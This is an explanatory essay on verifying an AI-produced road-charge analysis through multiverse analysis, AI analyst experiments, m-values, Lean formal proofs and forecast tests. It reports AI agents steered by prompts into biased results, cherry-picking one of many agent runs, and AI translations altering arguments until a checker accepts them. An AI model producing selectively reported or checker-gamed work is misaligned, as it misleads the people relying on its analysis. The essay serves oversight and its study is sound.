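In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that requires all federal agencies to publish the data and models, including source code, behind influential scientific information when they hold them and the law allows it. The order makes exceptions for sensitive personal and confidential business information, so as written it does not bar agencies from using a study like Six Cities. The White House issued guidance that June, and agencies began publishing their plans in August.

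The order's supporters pointed to failed replications and falling public trust in science. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. Their main objection was that it puts political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. An appointee who disliked a finding could cite missing data, or almost any ordinary uncertainty, as grounds for discarding it.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The important test is whether somebody competent and independent has rerun a study's analysis. Regulators may be tempted to check instead whether the data are public, because that is easy to establish. A council could require a rerun for every decisive estimate, normally from public data, or by a jointly chosen checker where privacy prevents publication. It should adopt the requirement before it sees any results and apply it equally to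 evidence for and against the charge.

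## Testing the analyses that were not reported

Even if the statistician reruns the road-charge regression and gets the same number, the AI may have reported only the most convenient of the many analyses it could have run. To estimate how drivers respond to a charge, an analyst must choose which cities to compare, which years to cover, which other influences on traffic to allow for and which statistical method to use. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Four reasonable samples of cities, three periods, five sets of other influences and four methods give 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 240 specifications, of which the report presents one.

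Choosing among analyses weakens the usual test for chance results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If charges had no effect and an analyst tried 20 unrelated tests, the probability that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests that use the same data are related, so 20 of them would produce at least one significant result less than 64% of the time, but usually more than 5% of the time.

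The analyst need not be dishonest. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which someone runs a single test but chooses it after seeing the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. Multiverse analysis addresses this by running all the defensible specifications and reporting the range of results.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

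In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 research teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All the teams got the same survey data. They were promised co-authorship whatever they found, so they had little reason to look for a striking result.

The teams that produced numerical results submitted 1,253 statistical models. About 25% showed a significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions, expertise and beliefs in detail, but these factors left 95% of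 the variation in the estimates unexplained.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) objected in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that the teams disagreed much less than this suggests. On a standardised scale, 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, very close to no effect. In their *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke accepted the point but noted that more than a quarter of the conclusions had still supported the hypothesis. A council should therefore ask how many analyses show a fall in traffic large enough to justify the charge, rather than how many show a statistically significant fall.

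Engzell (2023) raised a second objection in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. Engzell argued that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose between measures of immigration and among six policies, and that "it would be remarkable if results did not vary". Breznau and Rinke (2023) replied in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a general hypothesis and data that seem to suit it.

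An older study, in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, had a similar problem. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which also compared several analysts, cites a reanalysis that found the teams had interpreted the question in four ways. A council can avoid this kind of disagreement by defining exactly what it wants to estimate, but experiments with AI analysts suggest that plenty of other disagreement would remain.

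### AI analysts with opposing beliefs

George Borjas and Nate Breznau later compared 42 of the 73 teams according to their prior beliefs. Each team had estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The anti-immigration teams' estimates were on average 2.8 percentage points lower than the pro-immigration teams'. The original study had found no significant link between beliefs and results, so the size of this gap between human teams is open to dispute.

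Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether AI agents would show the same pattern. They gave each agent the immigration data, a short description of a scientist with strong views for or against immigration, and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief, and did the same for questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

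On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 percentage points, 72% as large as the human gap. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support. The agents still produced a gap of 0.8 points, so their choices alone could create one. Opposing beliefs also led to different results on the other three questions.

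The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents explored. In one case, two agents saw nearly the same small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and decided to adjust for them. The agents' final choices widened the gap further. A gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity the agents would estimate.

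Reviewers found little wrong with most of the reports. An AI from a different company, working from a structured summary of each analysis, found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was good. But a council that hires one expert to read the method section could easily approve either side's report.

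Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a lobby group could run 100 agents for $168 and submit the report it liked best. A complete log of that run would not show that there were 99 others.

The experiment pushed the agents fairly hard. The descriptions told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and every round began with a reminder of their perspective. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) compared weaker and stronger pressure in 4,946 analyses, using four older models and three datasets and always specifying the quantity to estimate. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that openly encouraged a search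 for supporting results.

An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run passed 67% of the runs. It rejected 57% of those with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI analysis should disclose the exact prompts along with the data and code. A council should ask for the prompts too, since "estimate the effect of a road charge" and "make the case for a road charge" may produce different regressions.

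### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. For a reported estimate t,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with estimates ≤ t) and (share with estimates ≥ t).

The doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value. The m-value is based on what other analyses of the same data would have shown, while a p-value is based on what the same analysis might have shown with other data.

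Suppose reviewers accept 200 of the 240 road-charge specifications. The median estimate is an 8% fall in traffic, and only four of the 200, including the one in the report, show a fall of 15% or more. The smaller share is therefore 4/200, or 2%, and doubling it gives m = 0.04. The reported estimate could have a p-value of 0.001 and still be among the most extreme 4% of results. If the report had given an 8% fall, its m-value would have been close to 1.

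If honest analysts chose at random from the accepted specifications, about one in 20 would get an m-value below 0.05, so a low m-value does not prove that anyone picked the result on purpose. The unusual analysis might be the best one, for example if it were the only one to account for a new tram line. A high m-value does not show that a result is right either, since all 200 analyses could share the same faulty traffic counts.

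Usually nobody has a complete list of defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value using a method called the Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none, record every model the agents fit, remove those that fail review and use the rest as the comparison set. For the immigration question, 60 runs cost about $100 in total and produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of the estimates from those 4,392 spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval, the margin of error that a single analysis would report. The choice of analysis added more uncertainty than chance variation in the data.

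Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. If the teams had drawn their results at random from the agents' set, about 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that the agents' set was too narrow, since about 20% of the human results came from types of model the agents never used.

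### Agreement by imitation

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data on an American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. One hypothesis was about how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 5%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in their answers to this question.

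Two AI reviewers then criticised each report. After reading the criticism, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of their estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, apparently because they were copying. To measure trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they are right if they have seen each other's reports.

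### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao concluded that listing the analytic choices once and testing all the combinations is better than running many analysts and hoping they cover those combinations. They tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal, using the published data and code. Their agents reproduced every paper's main result and then produced 1,755 estimates from alternative specifications.

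An estimate counted as supporting a paper if it had the same sign as the published result and was statistically significant. The table gives five examples.

| Paper | Same sign | Same sign and significant | What the alternatives revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half as large as published |
| C | 95% | 3% | The original test overstated the amount of independent evidence |
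| E | 22% | 0% | The result came from comparisons with places that already had the policy |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The authors' preferred method held up well |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant results failed a further test |

Paper C's original test treated smaller units within each area as separate evidence, even though the policy applied to whole areas at once. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15. In Paper J, 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it, although the result looks fairly sturdy in the table. A high share of supporting analyses is not enough to establish a result if they all have the same flaw.

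In five of the ten papers, the data contradicted an explicit assurance that the results were robust. One said that a stricter way of calculating uncertainty did not change the results, but all its main estimates lost statistical significance. Another said that leaving out some of the places with the policy gave similar results, but doing so reduced the effect to about zero. A third wrongly said that its results were similar when the outcome was defined differently. The other two were wrong about diagnostic checks on their methods.

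These ten papers were not a random sample, so they can't show how common such problems are. A low share can also mean that a study had too little data to detect a real effect. Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous to protect their authors, so outsiders can't check the individual verdicts. A council could afford the method, which costs $28 to $96 per paper and takes the agents two to five hours.

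### A procedure for the council

The council could adapt this method to the road-charge report:

1. Fix the quantity to be estimated, such as the average percentage change in private cars entering the zone on weekdays in the first year of a charge.
2. Decide what result would support the verdict. If the charge pays for itself only when traffic falls by at least 10%, a significant fall of 4% does not count.
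3. Have someone other than the report's author, such as an AI from another company, list the reasonable options for every choice.
4. Have another party screen the list and write down a reason for each exclusion, before anyone sees the results.
5. Run all the remaining combinations and have someone else check the code.
6. Report the share that supports the verdict, the range of estimates, the m-value of the reported one and the choices that matter most.

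The separate code check is worth doing. In Gao and Xiao's project, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. For example, the real effect contaminated one agent's test for false effects.

In the invented example, suppose 50 of the 200 accepted specifications show a fall of at least 10%, so 25% support the verdict. If 45 of those 50 ignore new rail lines, the council can next ask whether rail lines opened in the cities that introduced charges, and the answer may do more to settle the question than the 25% figure.

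That share counts every specification equally, so it depends on how finely someone divides the options and is not the probability that the charge is worthwhile. Suppose half the analyses use one method and all support the charge, while the other half use another method and do not. Adding two slight variations of the second method cuts the share from 50% to 25%, although the council has learned almost nothing new. The screener should therefore merge near-duplicates.

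### Who decides which choices are defensible

Whoever screens the list can greatly affect the result. A supporter of the charge could exclude analyses that show a small effect, while an opponent could add weak ones until the effect seems to disappear. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad warn that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" without careful selection.

Different AI screeners can rate the same options differently. When Gao and Xiao repeated their assessment with another company's model, its ratings agreed with the first model's on only 66% of the options they could match, and its overall verdicts agreed on six of the ten papers. For one result, the share of supporting specifications was 78% in the first assessment and 0% in the second, mainly because the models disagreed about how to calculate statistical significance when very few units are under the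 policy. According to a third model, none of the available methods could give an informative p-value in that case.

The council should treat such a disagreement as a finding. If the verdict holds under one defensible way of calculating uncertainty and fails under another, councillors need to know that, and they couldn't learn it from a single percentage. Supporters and opponents of the charge could each propose options, and a statistician they both accept could screen them. The council should publish each rejected option with the reason for rejecting it, so that anyone can add it back and see whether the result changes.

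A list drawn up in advance will probably still have gaps. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracted 1,120 decisions from 207 of the analyses of the referee data from Bertran and colleagues' experiment. A third of the decisions did not fit Bertran and colleagues' fixed list of categories, and 7% to 9% appeared in the code but not in the written report. Whoever compiles the list should therefore read the code as well as the description of the method.

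AI analysts may also all overlook the same options. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams instead calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain the difference.

Using models from several companies helps only if at least one of them produces the missing option. In Gao and Xiao's assessment of another paper, the second model left out an adjustment for trends that had begun before the policy, and 46% of its specifications supported the published result, compared with 10% for the first model, which included the adjustment. In the cases they observed, leaving out an important option made a result look more robust than it was. Before running anything, the council could show the list to a transport economist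 and ask what is missing, which takes much less time than analysing the data.

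## Checking formal proofs

However many specifications the council runs, one that nobody listed could give a different answer. A mathematical proof, by contrast, covers every case that its statement describes. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so the council doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. But people still have to read the statement being proved, which is often the hard part for public questions.

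### How a proof checker works

As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must apply a rule from a fixed list. Let S(n) mean the number after n, so that 1 = S(0), 2 = S(1) and so on. Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Then

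2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

A program can confirm each step by matching it to a rule or a definition, whoever wrote it.

Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, works this way on a very large scale. The author writes a fairly compact proof, Lean expands it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. Errors in the larger tools that help authors find proofs can't let a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever those tools produce. As with other certificates, checking a proof takes far less work than finding one.

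Until recently, such proofs took so much work that few people could write them. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The kernel itself can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson used the episode to question the value of second checkers, because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replied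 that the false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, and that the independent checker's developers had already fixed theirs. An up-to-date copy of that checker should therefore have rejected the proof.

Lean's developers have since added a stronger safeguard, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that if standard set theory is consistent, con-leche's method cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also supply a version in another programming language. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a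 bug in Lean without being asked to.

### What people still have to read

Lean can show that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement the reader had in mind. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, this limit remains even after the strictest checks. Somebody therefore has to read:

- the statement proved, including every condition in it;
- the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use in turn;
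- the axioms, which are claims that the proof takes for granted.

The axioms a proof relies on are the easiest part to check. Lean can list them, and an ordinary proof uses only three standard ones. If the author left a gap, the list will include an extra axiom.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example of a misleading statement. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as

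for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a very short proof of its negation, and a careless reader could then report that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

The same thing could happen with the road charge. Suppose the AI formally proves that no household in the city's records with an income below 20,000 would pay more than 2% of its income. If the records give incomes in pence, the statement covers only households with less than £200 a year. There may be no such households, and then the statement would be true however much poor residents had to pay. The proof would pass every check, and only someone who read the definition of income would see the problem.

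The definitions to read can be long. In Xena's example, the classification of finite simple groups (a major theorem of algebra), the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions.

The formal statement may also be weaker than the advertised result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By Xena's count in November, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

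A formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal theorem is still proved, but the written argument may contain errors that the translation avoided. If the road-charge report came with a formal proof and a summary in plain English, the council would have to check the summary separately.

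The council can avoid some of these problems by having its own expert write the formal statement before the AI starts work. Lean includes a tool, comparator, that tests whether a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It builds the proof in an isolated environment because untrusted code could otherwise tamper with the computer doing the checking.

### Two proofs from November 2026

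The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release contained only Lean code, with no accompanying paper. The code is 17 million lines long.

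The formal statement takes one sentence. If the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement and the definition of the zeta function come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and did not depend on Alpöge or Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that experts had carefully vetted the statement.

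Four days later, OpenAI released a theorem about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI proved the minimum is about N√(log N) operations in the standard theoretical model. A blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof within a day.

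| | Riemann hypothesis | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| Who rebuilt the code | Dozens of people | One blogger, in about four hours |
| Source of the formal statement | Mathlib | OpenAI |
| How people compared it with the theorem proved | Two independent tools | An unofficial run of the comparison |
| Axioms | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| What checked the proof | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers | Lean's kernel |

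The Riemann proof was checked far more, though not because it was easier to handle. Sutherland (2026) published it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as a file of about 62 gigabytes. On a powerful computer, con-leche accepted the file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and anyone with similar equipment can repeat the test.

The check of the Fourier theorem is weaker because OpenAI wrote the statement that Ikesan compared the proof against. Someone therefore had to read that statement, and Maier found it short and consistent with the paper. Ikesan also tried a deliberately altered version of the theorem, which the comparison correctly rejected. The Lean proof does not cover one consequence described in the paper, about multiplying polynomials.

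### Proofs that nobody can survey

No person could read 17 million lines of proof and keep the argument in mind. Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 configurations and used a computer to check them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

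The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had done this for the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed part of it because a computer had reported a result, which Tymoczko compared to believing the outcome of an experiment.

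Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs they can follow. Later the proofs become too long for them, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a justification in itself. Tymoczko thought computers deserved more trust than Simon, but that relying on either was an appeal to authority.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, better checking methods would let people recognise more proofs without changing what a proof is. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians could then rely on a general proof checker that others had used and tested on unrelated theorems, instead of trusting special-purpose programs like Appel and Haken's.

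Tymoczko was right that such confidence rests partly on experience, since people have to believe that the checking programs and the computers worked. But accepting the Riemann proof is very different from accepting "Simon says", because the check doesn't depend on Claude's reputation and a sceptic can write a new checker and run it on the same file. Reading a proof can help people understand why the theorem is true, which a checker cannot do. The Riemann proof still lacked a complete human explanation five days after its release, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

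### Benefit rules, ballots and company accounts

Some public questions are close to mathematics because a law or an accounting rule already defines the calculation. Suppose a household gets a £1,000 benefit only if its income is below £20,000. If its income rises from £19,999 to £20,000, it ends up £999 worse off. If the council writes all its benefit rules as code, a program called a solver can search for households that lose money by earning more. It either finds one, which a clerk can confirm with a calculator, or proves that none exists under the coded rules.

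Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for this purpose, in 2021. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and write each piece of code beside the passage it implements. When the team did this for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

Code that has been formally proved correct can still follow the wrong rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money back from welfare recipients after spreading their yearly income evenly over two-week periods, although many had earned it unevenly. In 2019 a federal court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt claim based on this method was invalid. A formal proof that the software averaged incomes correctly would not have made the claims lawful.

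Vote counting also suits this approach, especially where voters rank the candidates and the count has many steps. Dirk Pattinson and Mukesh Tiwari showed in 2017 how a counting program can output every step along with the winner, so that any party can check the count with its own software. The check starts from the ballots as the computer recorded them, so officials still need the paper-ballot audits described earlier to find out whether the scanner read the ballots correctly.

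The *VeriFin* system applies the same idea to AI answers about company accounts. It takes the relevant figures from a company's official filings, turns them and the AI's claim into equations, and uses a solver to test whether they agree. *VeriFin* (2026) reports a test in which an AI gave 92 incorrect answers to 600 questions about American companies' filings. The system accepted none of the 92, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92.

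By the rule of thumb for samples without errors, a system that accepts none of 92 false claims could still accept about 3% of similar ones. The system was also cautious about true claims. In one comparison, it accepted 304 correct answers, while an AI judge accepted 166. If every answer outside the 92 was correct, the system did not accept about 200 correct ones.

Passing such a test shows that a number agrees with the filing, but doesn't show that the company reported honestly. *FinVerify* (2026), which describes another checker for financial claims, warns of "false assurance" and says that an accepted claim "is not an audit opinion". That system sends suspicious claims to a human reviewer and does not approve any by itself.

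### Putting a claim into checkable form

Most public claims are not stated as equations. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to using formal methods in fact-checking. Only 30 applied such methods directly to the reliability of public information. Another 57 described tools from other fields that fact-checkers might adopt, and the rest were background, such as regulations and surveys.

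They found no formal account of how to put a claim into checkable form. Professional fact-checkers use their judgement to decide what a claim like "unemployment is falling" covers, as the clerk did with "traffic". If an AI decides this wrongly, the solver may give a valid proof of a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it can survive scrutiny that a verdict without a proof would not.

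Kekatos and colleagues also found no formal account of how to correct a published verdict. If a city revises its traffic counts after the clerk has marked a claim as supported, the clerk has to change that label and work out which other conclusions relied on it. Logicians have studied how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, but Kekatos and colleagues found nobody applying this work to published fact-checks. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed relevant work.

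The survey also misreports a result from *VeriFin*. It says that *VeriFin* accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 was the number of questions, and only 92 answers were incorrect. A solver given the survey's figure would have had no reason to object to it, because finding the mistake requires opening the original paper.

### From a model to a city

Even a correct formal statement describes a model, which may leave out what matters in practice. OpenAI's Fourier theorem counts arithmetic operations but not the time a computer spends moving data, which Maier says dominates in real programs. For a million samples, the theorem would reduce the work by a factor of at most about four to five, even without the overhead that the model leaves out. Maier therefore expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

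A model of a road charge matches the world much less closely. Suppose the AI supplies a model of the city's traffic and proves that the charge's benefits exceed its costs whenever traffic falls by at least 10%. The proof would cover every such fall, including combinations of routes and departure times that nobody had thought to test. The AI would also have to state its assumptions, such as that drivers choose the cheapest route, that an hour is worth £12 to each of them and that bus fares stay the same.

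Those assumptions are ordinary claims about people and prices, and the council has to test them with the same kinds of evidence as before. Making "traffic falls by 10%" a condition of the theorem doesn't make it any more likely. The theorem would still be true if drivers in some city ignored the charge, and the council can't tell from the proof whether its own city is like that.

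## Deriving predictions and waiting for the outcome

The road-charge report forecasts that traffic in the zone will fall by 15% within a year. The council can check this by waiting and counting cars, although no proof can show in advance how the city's drivers will respond to a charge. Nobody needs to understand the report's regression to compare the count with the forecast, so the comparison can expose a wrong conclusion that nobody could judge when the report arrived. As with other checks, people have to agree beforehand on what result would pass.

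### Setting the terms

A usable prediction states an outcome, a date, a measure and a probability. "Traffic will ease noticeably" is too vague to be proved wrong. The council could instead ask for a prediction such as "There is an 84% chance that at least 10% fewer private cars will enter the zone on weekdays in the first twelve months of the charge than in the twelve months before." The wording should also cover foreseeable problems, such as cameras failing for a month.

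The outcome should be one on which rival accounts disagree. If traffic has been falling by 2% a year anyway, supporters and opponents of the charge would both predict a further fall, so that result would favour neither side. Many forecasting questions have this weakness. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about threats to humanity. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. An AI could build a good record on such questions while knowing very little about road charges.

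Somebody also has to decide what the result means. After Stockholm tried a road charge in 2006, the city and about half of the neighbouring municipalities held referendums. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a majority in the city wanted to keep the charge, but most votes in the county as a whole were against it. *The Stockholm congestion charging system* reports that the new national government then spent a few weeks considering how to interpret the outcome. For its traffic forecast, the council can name an auditor whom both sides accept and specify the counts the auditor will use.

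Finally, the forecast should be public before the event. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to existing benchmarks when prompts simulated forecasting from an earlier date, but that its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. The simulated forecasts probably did better because the model had already trained on the data it was supposed to predict, a problem Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) raise about such tests.

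Every forecast should be published, including the wrong ones. Otherwise, a lobby group could secretly file 32 different forecasts, one for each way that five yes-or-no outcomes can turn out, and publish only the one that was right on all five.

### What one result is worth

Suppose a transport consultant hired by the charge's opponents expects a fall of only 5%. Both forecasts are normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so each forecaster thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the result will be within 5 points of their central figure. If traffic falls by x%, the evidence favours the report over the consultant by a ratio of

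exp(−(x − 15)²/50) / exp(−(x − 5)²/50) = exp(0.4 × (x − 10)).

| Observed fall | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 5% | The consultant, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 10% | Neither |
| 12% | The report, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 15% | The report, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 20% | The report, by 55 to 1 |

A 12% fall in traffic is much closer to the report's figure than to the consultant's, but it would raise a councillor's confidence in the report only from 50% to 69%. Even if the report is right, there is a 16% chance that traffic will fall by less than 10%, which would be evidence for the consultant's figure.

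Five independent outcomes of the same strength would give 2.2255⁵, or about 55 to 1. Car entries, queue lengths and exhaust fumes in the same zone all depend on how many people drive there, so they are not independent. Results from five different cities would be closer to independent.

The ratio also compares only these two accounts. A 30% fall would favour the report by almost 3,000 to 1, but it would be three standard deviations from the report's own forecast, so it would be sensible to conclude that both forecasters had missed something.

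Real forecasts of the effects of road charges have been fairly accurate. In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013) compared Stockholm's forecasts with the actual changes in bottlenecks, public transport use, driving in the centre and traffic on surrounding roads. They judged that the transport model had predicted all of these well enough for planners' purposes. In Gothenburg, West, Börjesson and Engelson found that the forecast fall in traffic was close to the actual one at peak times but too small at other times. They had to adjust the model's assumptions about the value of travel time to match the outcome. A match obtained this way doesn't count as a successful prediction, so the revised model needs a new test.

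### When fuel prices rise in the same year

Suppose fuel prices jump just after the charge begins. The council's economist estimates that this alone would cut traffic by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The report now implies a total fall of 20%, and the consultant's forecast implies 10%. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points.

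The same 12% fall now favours the consultant by 1.8 to 1. The test is also weaker, since even the exact 20% fall that the report now implies would favour the report by only 2.7 to 1, instead of 7.4 to 1. The economist's estimate strongly affects these ratios, and both sides will be tempted to dispute it once they have seen the counts.

It is better to plan for such events, for example by predicting the difference in traffic between this city and several similar cities without a charge, since higher fuel prices would affect them all. The council could also switch the charge on and off. If traffic falls when the charge begins, recovers when it stops and falls again when it returns, a single rise in fuel prices is a poor explanation. Stockholm ran its charge as a full-scale trial for seven months, then switched it off for evaluation and a referendum, and the government later decided to bring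 it back in August 2007 (Hamilton, 2010). Trials can be expensive, though. Hamilton notes that Stockholm's system cost too much to build and run, according to several analyses.

The council could go further and randomise the charge, drawing lots to decide in which weeks it applies, so that weather, fuel prices and school holidays have no systematic connection with it. If this halved both forecasters' standard deviations to 2.5 points, a 12% fall would favour the report by about 25 to 1. That is probably optimistic, because some of the uncertainty is about how strongly drivers respond, which no experimental design can remove from a forecast made in advance. A weekly lottery may also fail to measure the effect of a permanent charge. Drivers might postpone trips until a free week, which would exaggerate the effect, while few would sell a car or move house over a charge that comes and goes.

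### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can alter what it predicts. Suppose traffic would fall by 18% if nobody heard a forecast, but each percentage point of decline the council announces brings back enough drivers to reduce the fall by 0.2 points. Announcing 18% would produce a fall of 14.4%. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest looking for fixed points, which are predictions that remain accurate after people have heard them. Here the fixed point is 15%, because 18 − 0.2 × 15 = 15. Some situations have several fixed points, as when a bank will survive if people expect it to and fail if they don't.

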